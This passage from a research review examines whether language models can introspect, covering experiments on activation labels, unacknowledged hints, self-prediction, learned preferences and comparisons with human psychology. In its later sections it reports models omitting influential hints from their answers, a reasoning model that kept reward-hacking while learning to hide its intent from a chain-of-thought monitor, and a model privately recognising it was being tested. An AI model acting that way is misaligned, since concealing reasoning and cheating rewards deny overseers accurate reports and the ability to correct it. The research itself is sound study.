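In a second method, researchers leave the model's activations alone and ask it to predict labels computed from them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines two studies of this kind. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They recorded the model's activations h for each one and calculated a score along a chosen direction w:

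s = w · h

Researchers labelled each description by whether its score was high or low. In a new conversation, they showed the model some descriptions with their labels and asked it to label another. The model did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

One of the two ways the researchers chose the direction w was to train a classifier on the activations to separate ethical from unethical actions. With this direction, the labels depend mostly on whether an action is ethical, which anyone can judge from the text. The model could therefore succeed by associating one label with unethical actions, without reading its activations.

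Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ethical and unethical labels before training the classifier. The new direction had no clear meaning, but the labels still depended on the model's activations as strictly as before. A model that could read those activations could in principle still learn the pattern from the examples. But the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

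The other way used the directions along which the activations varied most. For these labels, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer. With the same number of examples as the model, it predicted the labels at least as well.

The two controls show that the original success is not evidence of privileged access, but neither shows that models can't read their activations. A model might use its internal states even when the text alone would have been enough. Shuffled labels are also a very demanding test. People can report that they are in pain but not the combined activity of a random set of their neurons, and nobody concludes from this that they can't introspect.

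The second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), concerned conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt claims. A prompt might claim, for example, that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's layers favoured "Paris" and "Rome", sorted each measurement into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from 30 labelled examples. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on just the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt:

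| Model and what it predicted | Model's accuracy | Accuracy from the two names alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the prompt's answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the prompt's answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on simple properties such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names more easily. The comparison favours the classifier, which could learn from up to 450 examples. But it still shows that much of the information needed for the task is in the names.

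Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the prompt's answer, such as "Rome". The model then predicted that this answer was stronger and the learned one weaker, which they took as evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that this would also happen if the model inferred its prediction from the names, because the injection changes how it represents one of them. A better test would use only prompts for which the names suggest one group and the model's activations put the answer in another.

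## A model's explanations of why it answered as it did

When someone says "I know this word," they are describing their own memory, and a recognition test can show whether they are right. "I chose this condo because of the natural light" is a claim about a cause, and it implies that the speaker would have been less likely to choose the condo if it had less light. Usually nobody can check this, because the person chooses only once and no record shows what caused the decision.

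Older computer programs often avoided this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that followed explicit rules and could explain its advice by displaying the rule it had just used. A language model has no such rules to display.

Researchers can still test an explanation by changing the supposed cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate thousands of unexpected answers this way. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program with the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

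effect of a cue = rate of the behaviour with the cue − rate without it

Here the effect is 26/30 − 1/30, or 83 percentage points, so the names had misled the model. Even a test this clear doesn't show how the model got from the names to the wrong range, and it depends on someone thinking of the right change to try. Karvonen and colleagues found the agent's written explanations often compelling but did not treat them as correct, and scored models only on the measured effects of the changes.

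### How people explain their choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they made a choice and don't notice that they don't know. In one of their experiments, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

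Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using theories about what generally influences choices, which they share with the people around them. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their quality, so quality comes to mind as the reason. If so, an outsider who knows only the situation should give the same reasons as the person who chose, and in several experiments outsiders did. Because shared theories are often right, a correct explanation is not evidence of direct access.

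Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this argument was very hard to disprove. If a wrong explanation shows that people lack access, and a right one shows only that their theory happened to fit, no result can count against the argument. They also pointed out that the researchers had discovered the effect of position by comparing many people's choices, while each shopper had made only one choice and had nothing to compare it with.

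Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned whether the shoppers were wrong. Suppose people look at the stockings from left to right and switch to the latest pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far. They will choose the last pair most often, but they will choose it because it compared well with the others. "It seemed the best quality" would then be a true, if incomplete, report of the immediate cause.

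People also do well on some questions about causes. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best result so far is a correlation of about 0.80 between how heavily people said they weighed an option's attributes and how heavily they actually did. People would be unlikely to do so well by relying on a shared theory of what people want, because people want different things. Nisbett and Wilson seem to have been right that people sometimes make up reasons without noticing, but they generalised too far when they wrote that people have little or no access to the processes behind their judgements.

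In work published from 1980 onwards, Ericsson and Simon argued that the accuracy of people's reports about their thinking depends on when they give them. People who think aloud while solving a problem can describe fairly accurately what they are attending to. Their explanations afterwards are less reliable, because they have to remember what they were thinking or work it out.

### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

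Language models can also write about their reasons before or after they answer. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, but the model might have given the same answer without the written steps, or the steps might leave out something that mattered. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested whether the steps affected Claude models' answers by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

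An explanation written after an answer can't have influenced the answer. If the explanation is accurate, the model may have drawn on its stored states from before the answer, or it may have worked out a likely reason from the text.

The best-known case of reconstruction comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

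Claude had learned from many texts that teach this method, so it could describe the method without any information about what it had just computed. This is very close to what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. But the example has limits, because "How did you do that?" is often a request for a method, and a teacher who had remembered the sum might give the same reply. The question also concerns steps within a single forward pass. People can't describe how they recognise a face, but they can often say which fact changed their mind. Similarly, a model might be unable to report how it adds but able to report which part of a prompt influenced it.

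### Hints that models follow but do not mention

Researchers usually study models' reports about a prompt's influence by adding a hint to the prompt. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D when the hint is present, they conclude that the hint caused the switch and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

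Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the examples so that the correct option always came in the same position. These cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These rates are low, but older models probably did worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models described such cues much more reliably than non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o.

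Young then tried the same kinds of hint on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged them least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that played on the tendency to agree with others, such as a suggested answer, and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

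These rates are less exact than they look. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The hint also may not have caused every switch. If a model gives four options equal probability, any extra sentence might tip it towards a different one, which would be the hinted option about a third of the time by chance. Young prevented random sampling from changing the answers, but this doesn't rule out chance switches of this kind, and in those cases the model had no influence to acknowledge.

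Models might also leave out a hint simply because nobody asked about it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B questions with a hint and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. The answer would have changed in about half of the cases, but the model said so in only 8.6%, so asking directly was not enough, at least for this small model.

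Hint experiments measure whether a model's explanations are accurate, but they are a poor test of whether the model has access to its own reasoning. Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that mentions it may be guessing at its influence, as an attentive reader could. A model may also register the hint's influence and leave it out of the explanation. Researchers need other designs to find out whether accurate explanations draw on internal states.

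### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared a model with an outsider that had the same evidence. A typical question gave the model the opening of a sentence, such as "Early in 1931, the", and asked for the second character of what it would write next. If the model would continue with "Kingdom", the correct answer is "i". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

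The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted them. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not make it as accurate as Llama at predicting Llama's answers.

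This design controls for public cues by giving both models the same prompts and the same record of behaviour, so an advantage must come from something else. It could come from facts the first model had stored about itself before the experiment, although before training the models did little better than if they had always guessed the most common answer.

The predictions also followed changes in behaviour. Binder and colleagues changed how GPT-4o responded by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Predictions based on a fixed self-description would have continued to match the old behaviour.

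Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out what it would write ("Kingdom") and then picks out the second letter. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that this kind of self-simulation gives a model privileged access but argues that it doesn't require second-order computation. Some philosophers think people learn about their beliefs in a similar way. To find out whether you believe it will rain, you consider whether it will rain, without having to inspect the belief.

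Self-simulation also doesn't reveal a model's reasons. A model can correctly predict "i" without any information about why it would write "Kingdom". The advantage disappeared when the researchers asked a question closer to one about causes. They trained Llama to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict features of longer texts, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. This would be expected if they rely on self-simulation, since a model can hardly compose a whole story in a single forward pass.

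### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Plunkett and colleagues asked about reasons more directly, in the experiment with condos and refrigerators. For each of 100 imaginary people, they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The person always chose the option with the higher score:

score = w(1) × a(1) + w(2) × a(2) + … + w(5) × a(5)

Here a(1) to a(5) are the values of the option's attributes, such as ceiling height, on a common scale, and w(1) to w(5) are the person's weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices per person and were never given the weights. The correlations between reported and actual weights were 0.54 and 0.50, so the reports accounted for about 29% and 25% of the variation (the square of each correlation).

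The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and an imaginary person was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also gave their reports in new conversations, where they couldn't see their earlier choices. As a check, the researchers asked the original models, without the extra training, to report their weights. Those reports barely correlated with the trained models' weights (0.10 and −0.01).

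Plunkett and colleagues improved the reports by training the models further on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, then tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the best result for humans. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second improvement is weaker evidence of access, because the weights for the new characters came from the models' ordinary ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like, and an outsider with similar ideas might guess them.

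Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reports could come from a stored self-description even for the random weights. A model could learn from 50 choices that Macbeth wants high ceilings, store this as a fact about Macbeth, and use it both to choose condos and to answer questions. Its report would then be true and name a real cause of its choices. But because the report comes in a new conversation, it can describe only what the model generally prefers, not how it made a particular earlier choice.

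Atkinson and colleagues tested whether choices and reports in open models come from the same components. They ranked the components they had trained by importance for one task, either choosing or reporting, then switched on only the top few and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover that behaviour than models with inaccurate reports. Accurate reports and choices therefore seem to depend on many of the same components, though those components could still be storing a fact about Macbeth. They also describe a possible "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are accurate even though they come from a mechanism unrelated to the one behind its choices.

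### Whether explanations help others predict a model

The explanations that users normally see concern particular answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested these by asking whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the benefit of the explanation is

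gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 30%, the share of errors that the explanation removed (0.09/0.30). For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

An outsider's explanation might help just as much. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

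| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the differences as evidence of privileged access. The differences are consistent but small. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so an outsider could supply most of what made the explanations useful. The model's general opinions about which factors matter could account for the rest. A model that usually gives age a lot of weight will tend to mention age in its explanation and rely on it for the next patient, whether or not age decided the first case.

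Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five of the predicting models into giving the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with the numbers equal, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

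### Training models to explain themselves

Training might help if a model's ordinary explanations leave out real causes. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B rarely mentioned that a hint had affected its answer. They then trained it to state whether its answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Training raised the rate at which it got both parts right from 8.9% to 83.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same training on Qwen's behaviour, got both right 58.1% of the time.

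Li and colleagues found a similar advantage when models had to predict the effect of altering their activations or describe what their own features respond to. But when describing features, Llama 3 8B did as well on those of its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, as Llama 3.1 8B did itself. Qwen3-8B did worse, and so did the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Having activations similar to those of the model being described apparently helps, so a closely related model can have much of the access that a model has to itself.

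A model's behaviour also shifts during training, so the explanations it learns from go out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, then tested whether the explanations it gave matched that behaviour or its new behaviour. Where the two called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. The explanations followed the new behaviour only when the researchers also kept the model's behaviour fairly close to the original during training.

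Guo and colleagues also replaced all the explanations with ones that described Llama 3.1 8B, which were right about Qwen only 53% of the time. The trained Qwen still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. In another test, they copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model the researchers had trained without holding its behaviour steady.

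These results are strong evidence against a stored self-description, since no training example described the new behaviour. Self-simulation could still explain them. The model can say what it would answer without a hint by working out the answer while ignoring the hint. That calculation uses the same parts of the model as an ordinary answer, so it would change whenever the model's behaviour changed.

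Karvonen and colleagues tested a broader range of causes, such as the names that had misled Gemma. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter a given behaviour. After training, each model predicted its own behaviour better, even for planted hints, which the training had not included. But when they also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, it did so as accurately as the other model predicted its own.

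| Study | What the models had to predict | Did a model predict itself better than another model did? |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Yes, 48.5% against 31.8% for Llama 70B |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or challenge would change the answer | No, 74.5% against 76.5% for Llama 70B |
| Li and colleagues | Whether and how the answer would change without a hint | Yes, 83.4% against 58.1% for Qwen3-8B |
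| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether a change to the prompt would alter a behaviour | No |

Response length may partly explain the mixed results. A model can silently work out a one-letter answer but probably not a long piece of code or a story, and many of the behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied occurred in long responses. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Binder and colleagues and Li and colleagues both asked about hints and got opposite results. The two studies used different models and worded the task differently, and nobody has yet shown which difference mattered.

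Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write full explanations instead of answering yes or no. Training made the explanations more persuasive, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong. On new cases, the explanations therefore misled strong models that were trying to predict the explained model's behaviour, though they helped weak ones.

### Insincere explanations

A model may give a false explanation even when it could have given a true one. When GPT-5.2 cited a principle against active measures, it may have had no usable information about the effect of gender and supplied a respectable reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Or it may have had that information, but its training discouraged it from admitting that it valued men and women differently. In the second case, the explanation would be insincere, because it would hide or contradict something the model could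 have reported, and it would not be a failure of direct access or inference.

Models sometimes seem to hold back what they could report. Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged a hint in their private reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their answers to the user only 28.6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since reasoning is usually longer than an answer, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Leaving something out of a short answer also isn't necessarily insincere. But if a model has written about a hint in its reasoning, lack of information can't explain why its answer omits the hint.

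Young also describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If it simply could not detect when a hint had influenced it, both rates should have been low. Its explanations seem to depend partly on which influences it has learned to mention.

Researchers can test whether a model is insincere or ignorant by changing its incentive to report information while leaving the information in place. For example, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned not to reveal the intention but kept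 cheating. The simplest explanation is that it had learned to withhold the intention, though it may instead have learned to cheat without first planning to in writing. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

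## Whether the comparison between people and models holds

Someone who feels sure that they know "sextant" can be right for several different reasons, and so can a model that says it was unsure of a date. This likeness supports a fairly modest argument:

1. People's feelings that they know a word can be accurate without coming from the stored word.
2. The accuracy of such a feeling therefore doesn't show what the feeling is based on.
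3. A language model's self-report can also be accurate whether it comes from the internal state it describes or from something else, such as the text of the conversation.
4. To find out what a model's self-report is based on, researchers therefore have to change the possible bases separately and see which changes alter the report.

The argument requires only that a feeling can be accurate without direct access to the target word. Supporters of direct access can accept that, even if they think the inferential view is wrong about most tip-of-the-tongue states.

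A model's report "I was unsure of that answer" can be true whether the model reads its earlier state, infers it from by-products, reconstructs it from the text or repeats a stored self-description. Researchers would therefore need separate tests for models even if psychologists proved that every tip-of-the-tongue state comes straight from the stored word. The research on people is useful mainly because it supplies designs for those tests and sixty years of experience of how such tests go wrong.

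### Why models need not infer just because people do

Writers sometimes make a stronger argument in place of the modest one. They argue that people's reports about their own minds are inferences and that models learned to talk about themselves from people, so models' self-reports must be inferences too.

The claim about people already goes beyond the evidence, since a partly active word may contribute to some tip-of-the-tongue states. Extending the claim to models has even weaker support, because human writing gives a model people's words for mental processes but not necessarily the processes themselves. For example, Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, as a person would, but it had used a different method that it didn't learn from people.

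Koriat argued that people infer whether they know a word because human memory has no directory that shows whether the word is stored. That reason doesn't apply to language models, which keep an exact record of some of their earlier states in the keys and values that later tokens can draw on. A model may not use that record when it describes its own reasoning, but researchers can't assume that it has to infer because people do.

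*Me, Myself, and π* reports that models develop introspective abilities in ordinary training, without anyone teaching them, and compares this to accounts of how human metacognition emerges. But a similar origin would not imply a similar mechanism. The paper also found that introspective performance did not transfer easily between models or tasks, which is a reason to distrust any general claim about what "models" do.

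Lederman and Mahowald use the comparison more carefully. They first showed by experiment that two models often detect an injected concept without identifying it, and only afterwards noted a resemblance to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. They read that account as saying that a person really does notice something unusual and then makes up the details. Their results about the models don't depend on whether this reading is correct.

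### Where people and models differ

Psychologists accept a person's report of a tip-of-the-tongue state, then use recognition tests to see how well the feeling predicts recognition. Xia and colleagues had to reverse this order for models. They first sorted the failures by whether the model could recognize the answer, and then looked at its reports, because a model that reports a tip-of-the-tongue state may only be repeating what people write when they are stuck for a word.

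Philosophers disagree about what the tip-of-the-tongue feeling consists of. Joëlle Proust describes it as partly bodily, involving activity in the tongue muscle, which would mean a language model couldn't have it. Others think it consists partly of grasping the missing word's meaning, and a model might come closer to doing that. Researchers can set this dispute aside when they ask what a report is based on. If a model's tip-of-the-tongue reports reliably picked out the words it could recognise, researchers would need to explain why, whether or not the model felt anything.

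A tip-of-the-tongue (TOT) report can be checked against a target, the word the person is trying to recall. A model's statement that it knows a fact can be checked in the same way, so the memory experiments apply fairly directly to it. An explanation of a choice often has no such target, so Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers are a closer precedent for explanations than TOTs are.

Models are much easier to experiment on than people. When students came up with the same wrong word a week apart, they may have remembered saying it. Researchers can restart a model from the same point as often as they like, and nothing carries over between runs. They can also change one word of the prompt, or keep the prompt and change the activations.

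Researchers can also look inside a model for signals that don't appear in its answer. In trials where Qwen and Llama denied detecting an injected thought, Lederman and Mahowald compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the models' middle layers. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On ordinary questions whose answer was no, injections lowered the ratio, so the injections were not just making the models more likely to favor "yes" on any question.

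*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that it is realistic to ask for evidence about both a model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms, because researchers can observe every computation in a model, while psychologists have to infer mechanisms from behaviour. But even with a complete record of a model's activations, researchers still have to infer what they mean.

Direct comparisons of people and models would help, but they need to use the same materials. Xia and colleagues cite a study in which people who had failed to recall answers to general-knowledge questions picked the right one from four options 33.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The largest Qwen model recognised about 90% of the English words it had failed to produce. The gap could come from the questions, since one study tested general knowledge and the other tested words from their definitions. Xia and colleagues say the decisive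 missing control is to test people on the definitions from their study. They also cite Huff and Ulakci's 2025 comparison of human and model metamemory as part of the evidence that models have some signal of when they are right.

### Monkeys that decline a test

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals, which give no verbal reports. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose between a memory test and a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline. Hampton concluded that they knew when they remembered.

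The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that behaviour like this doesn't require metacognition. A weak memory of the picture might make the monkey less inclined to take the test, without the monkey representing anything about its own memory. Similarly, a language model may decline to answer because the question contains an unfamiliar name, without any internal state that represents what the model knows.

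According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, progress on animals came only when researchers combined evidence from behaviour with evidence from the brain, such as recordings that Kepecs and colleagues published in 2008. Finding brain activity that tracks confidence isn't enough, because the activity behind a decision also tracks confidence. Researchers need to know what each explanation predicts about that activity.

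### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out such predictions for simple decisions. Suppose someone watches moving dots and says whether they are going left or right. Let d be the true direction, −1 for left and 1 for right, and let a be the person's answer. The person receives a noisy internal signal, X(act), and answers "right" if it is above 0. Their confidence z is the probability that the answer is correct, given the answer and a signal X(conf):

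z = P(a = d | X(conf), a)

In the first-order model, the same signal produces both the answer and the confidence, so X(conf) = X(act). If the noise has a variance of 1 and both directions are equally likely, the confidence in an answer of "right" is

z = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × X(act)))

Suppose the dots are moving left but the signal happens to be 0.05. The person wrongly answers "right", with a confidence of about 52%. Because they answer "right" only when the signal is above 0, their confidence can never fall below 50%, so they could never tell that they had just made a mistake. Yet people often notice their mistakes immediately.

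In the postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the answer and adds to the original signal. If a person answers "right" and the new evidence points strongly to the left, their confidence in that answer can fall below 50%.

In the second-order model, the confidence signal is separate from the decision signal but correlated with it. The person estimates the decision signal from the confidence signal and their own answer. Suppose both signals have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the confidence signal is −0.5. The confidence signal alone implies only a 27% chance that the dots are moving right. But the person answered "right", which is evidence that the decision signal pointed that way, and this raises the chance to 51%.

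Fleming and Daw point out that judging one's own answer this way takes the same calculation as judging someone else's after watching the same dots, except that an onlooker's signal would usually be less closely correlated with the signal behind the answer. Second-order inference therefore doesn't guarantee privileged access, because an onlooker with a good enough signal could judge the answer equally well.

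Behaviour alone often doesn't distinguish between the three models. As the dots become clearer, people grow more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. Awareness of one's own mistakes could explain this pattern, but the first-order model predicts it too. Clear leftward dots rarely produce a rightward signal, and when they do, the signal is usually weak, so confidence is low.

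Measuring the internal signals would distinguish the first-order model from the other two. In the first-order model, a signal of a given strength always produces the same confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the postdecisional and second-order models, the relationship between signal and confidence depends on whether the answer is right. These signals are hard to measure in a person, but researchers can look for their counterparts in a language model.

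A correlation between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of self-monitoring. Stronger evidence would be a model choosing one of two answers and then giving its choice a 30% chance of being right. Researchers would have to turn off random sampling first, because sampling might select an answer to which the model had assigned only a 30% probability, and the low rating could then be explained without a second signal. The experiments on Gemma's trivia answers already count against a simple first-order account, because changing the activations behind an answer did not change Gemma's rating of it.

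Researchers should compare first-order and metacognitive models even when behaviour looks metacognitive, as a study of people's sense of control shows. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* (2022), people judged how far they were in control of an action while the delay and the amount of sensory noise varied. The noise changed how the delay affected their judgements, as it should if people take account of how unreliable their own perception is. But a first-order model, in which people don't estimate their own noise, could also explain this. The researchers concluded that these judgements did not involve metacognition.

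### An experiment with invented people

Researchers could train a model on texts about invented people, which would let them independently vary how familiar a question looks and whether the model has the answer, as psychologists did with pairs of words. They could use an open model and 400 invented people, such as "Tomas Verrin", in four groups of 100.

Half of the names would be familiar, appearing in 300 passages each, and the other half would appear in only 10. Ten of the passages about each person would state a birthplace for half the people in each group and omit it for the rest. The other 290 passages about each familiar person would contain little beyond the name, as a list of dinner guests does. If they contained more, the model might recall other facts about the familiar people, and researchers couldn't tell whether the name or those facts had affected its report.

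The researchers would train four copies of the model and rotate the names, so that each name appeared in every group once. They would then ask, "Do you know where Tomas Verrin was born?" and record the probability of "yes" before the model tried to answer. The two views predict different patterns:

| | Birthplace in the training texts | Birthplace not in the training texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Direct access: yes. Inference from familiarity: yes. | Direct access: no. Inference from familiarity: yes. |
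| **Unfamiliar name** | Direct access: yes. Inference from familiarity: no. | Direct access: no. Inference from familiarity: no. |

Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the average probability of "yes" is 80% and 60% in the top row and 40% and 20% in the bottom row. The two effects are then

effect of having the answer = [(80 − 60) + (40 − 20)] / 2 = 20 points

effect of familiarity = [(80 − 40) + (60 − 20)] / 2 = 40 points

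Both would contribute to the report, with familiarity having twice the effect.

The researchers would also have to check that the model had learned the birthplaces. A hint such as the town's first letter could help the model give a birthplace that it had stored but failed to produce, and these cases would be most like tip-of-the-tongue states. The model might also learn a birthplace better when the person's name is familiar, so the comparison should use familiar and unfamiliar people whose birthplaces the model produces about equally often.

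To test whether the model has information that its reports leave out, the researchers could train a probe on the model's activations. The probe would learn to distinguish facts about real people that the model can recall from those it can't, and the researchers would then apply it to the invented people. If the probe separated the left column from the right but the reports did not, the activations would contain information that the reports lacked.

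Researchers could then copy activations from a question about someone whose birthplace the model knows into a question about someone whose birthplace it doesn't know. Both names should be familiar, or both unfamiliar, so that the copying doesn't also change familiarity. If the model's report of whether it knows the birthplace changed from no to yes, the report would depend on something in those activations other than familiarity.

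This design would still not separate all four bases of a self-report. If reports depended on whether the model had the answer, the model might be accessing the stored fact directly or inferring from by-products of the search, such as part of a town's name becoming active. To separate these, researchers could add people who are linked to several towns where they worked but not to a birthplace. If the model's reports depended on how much information became active, whether or not it included the answer, as Koriat thinks people's do, the model should also report knowing where these people were born.

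The design also can't separate reconstruction from a stored self-description. Because the names are rotated, the visible question doesn't show which group a person belongs to, so reports from either source would be about the same in all four groups. Changing the question to "Do you know where the famous explorer Tomas Verrin was born?" would help, because the new wording should affect reconstruction but not a fixed self-description.

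### Reading the activations instead of asking

For practical purposes, researchers may not need self-reports. Xia and colleagues recommend that systems that need to know when a model's word is likely to be wrong "measure the model rather than ask it". Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives another reason to look inside models, which is that as they become more capable, more of their thinking may not appear in what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

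A probe can find only the property that researchers trained it to detect. Newer tools turn activations into words without a fixed list of properties. One of them, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's intermediate layers represent by averaging how small changes in the activations affect later computations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some parts of this average are very noisy. Their version discards groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

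A tool like this might show whether a first-letter hint helps a model retrieve a stored word or only narrows its search. Xia and colleagues say that settling this would require reading the target word from the model's internal states before the model gets the hint. If "unilateralism" already appeared in the middle layers while the model was answering "isolationism", retrieval would be a more likely explanation.

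Other tools produce whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt vectors. In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

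The training rewards descriptions that let the other copy rebuild the activations, but doesn't directly reward them for being true. The descriptions became more informative as training went on. Some false statements could remain, though, because the training penalizes them only slightly if they make little difference to the rebuilt vector.

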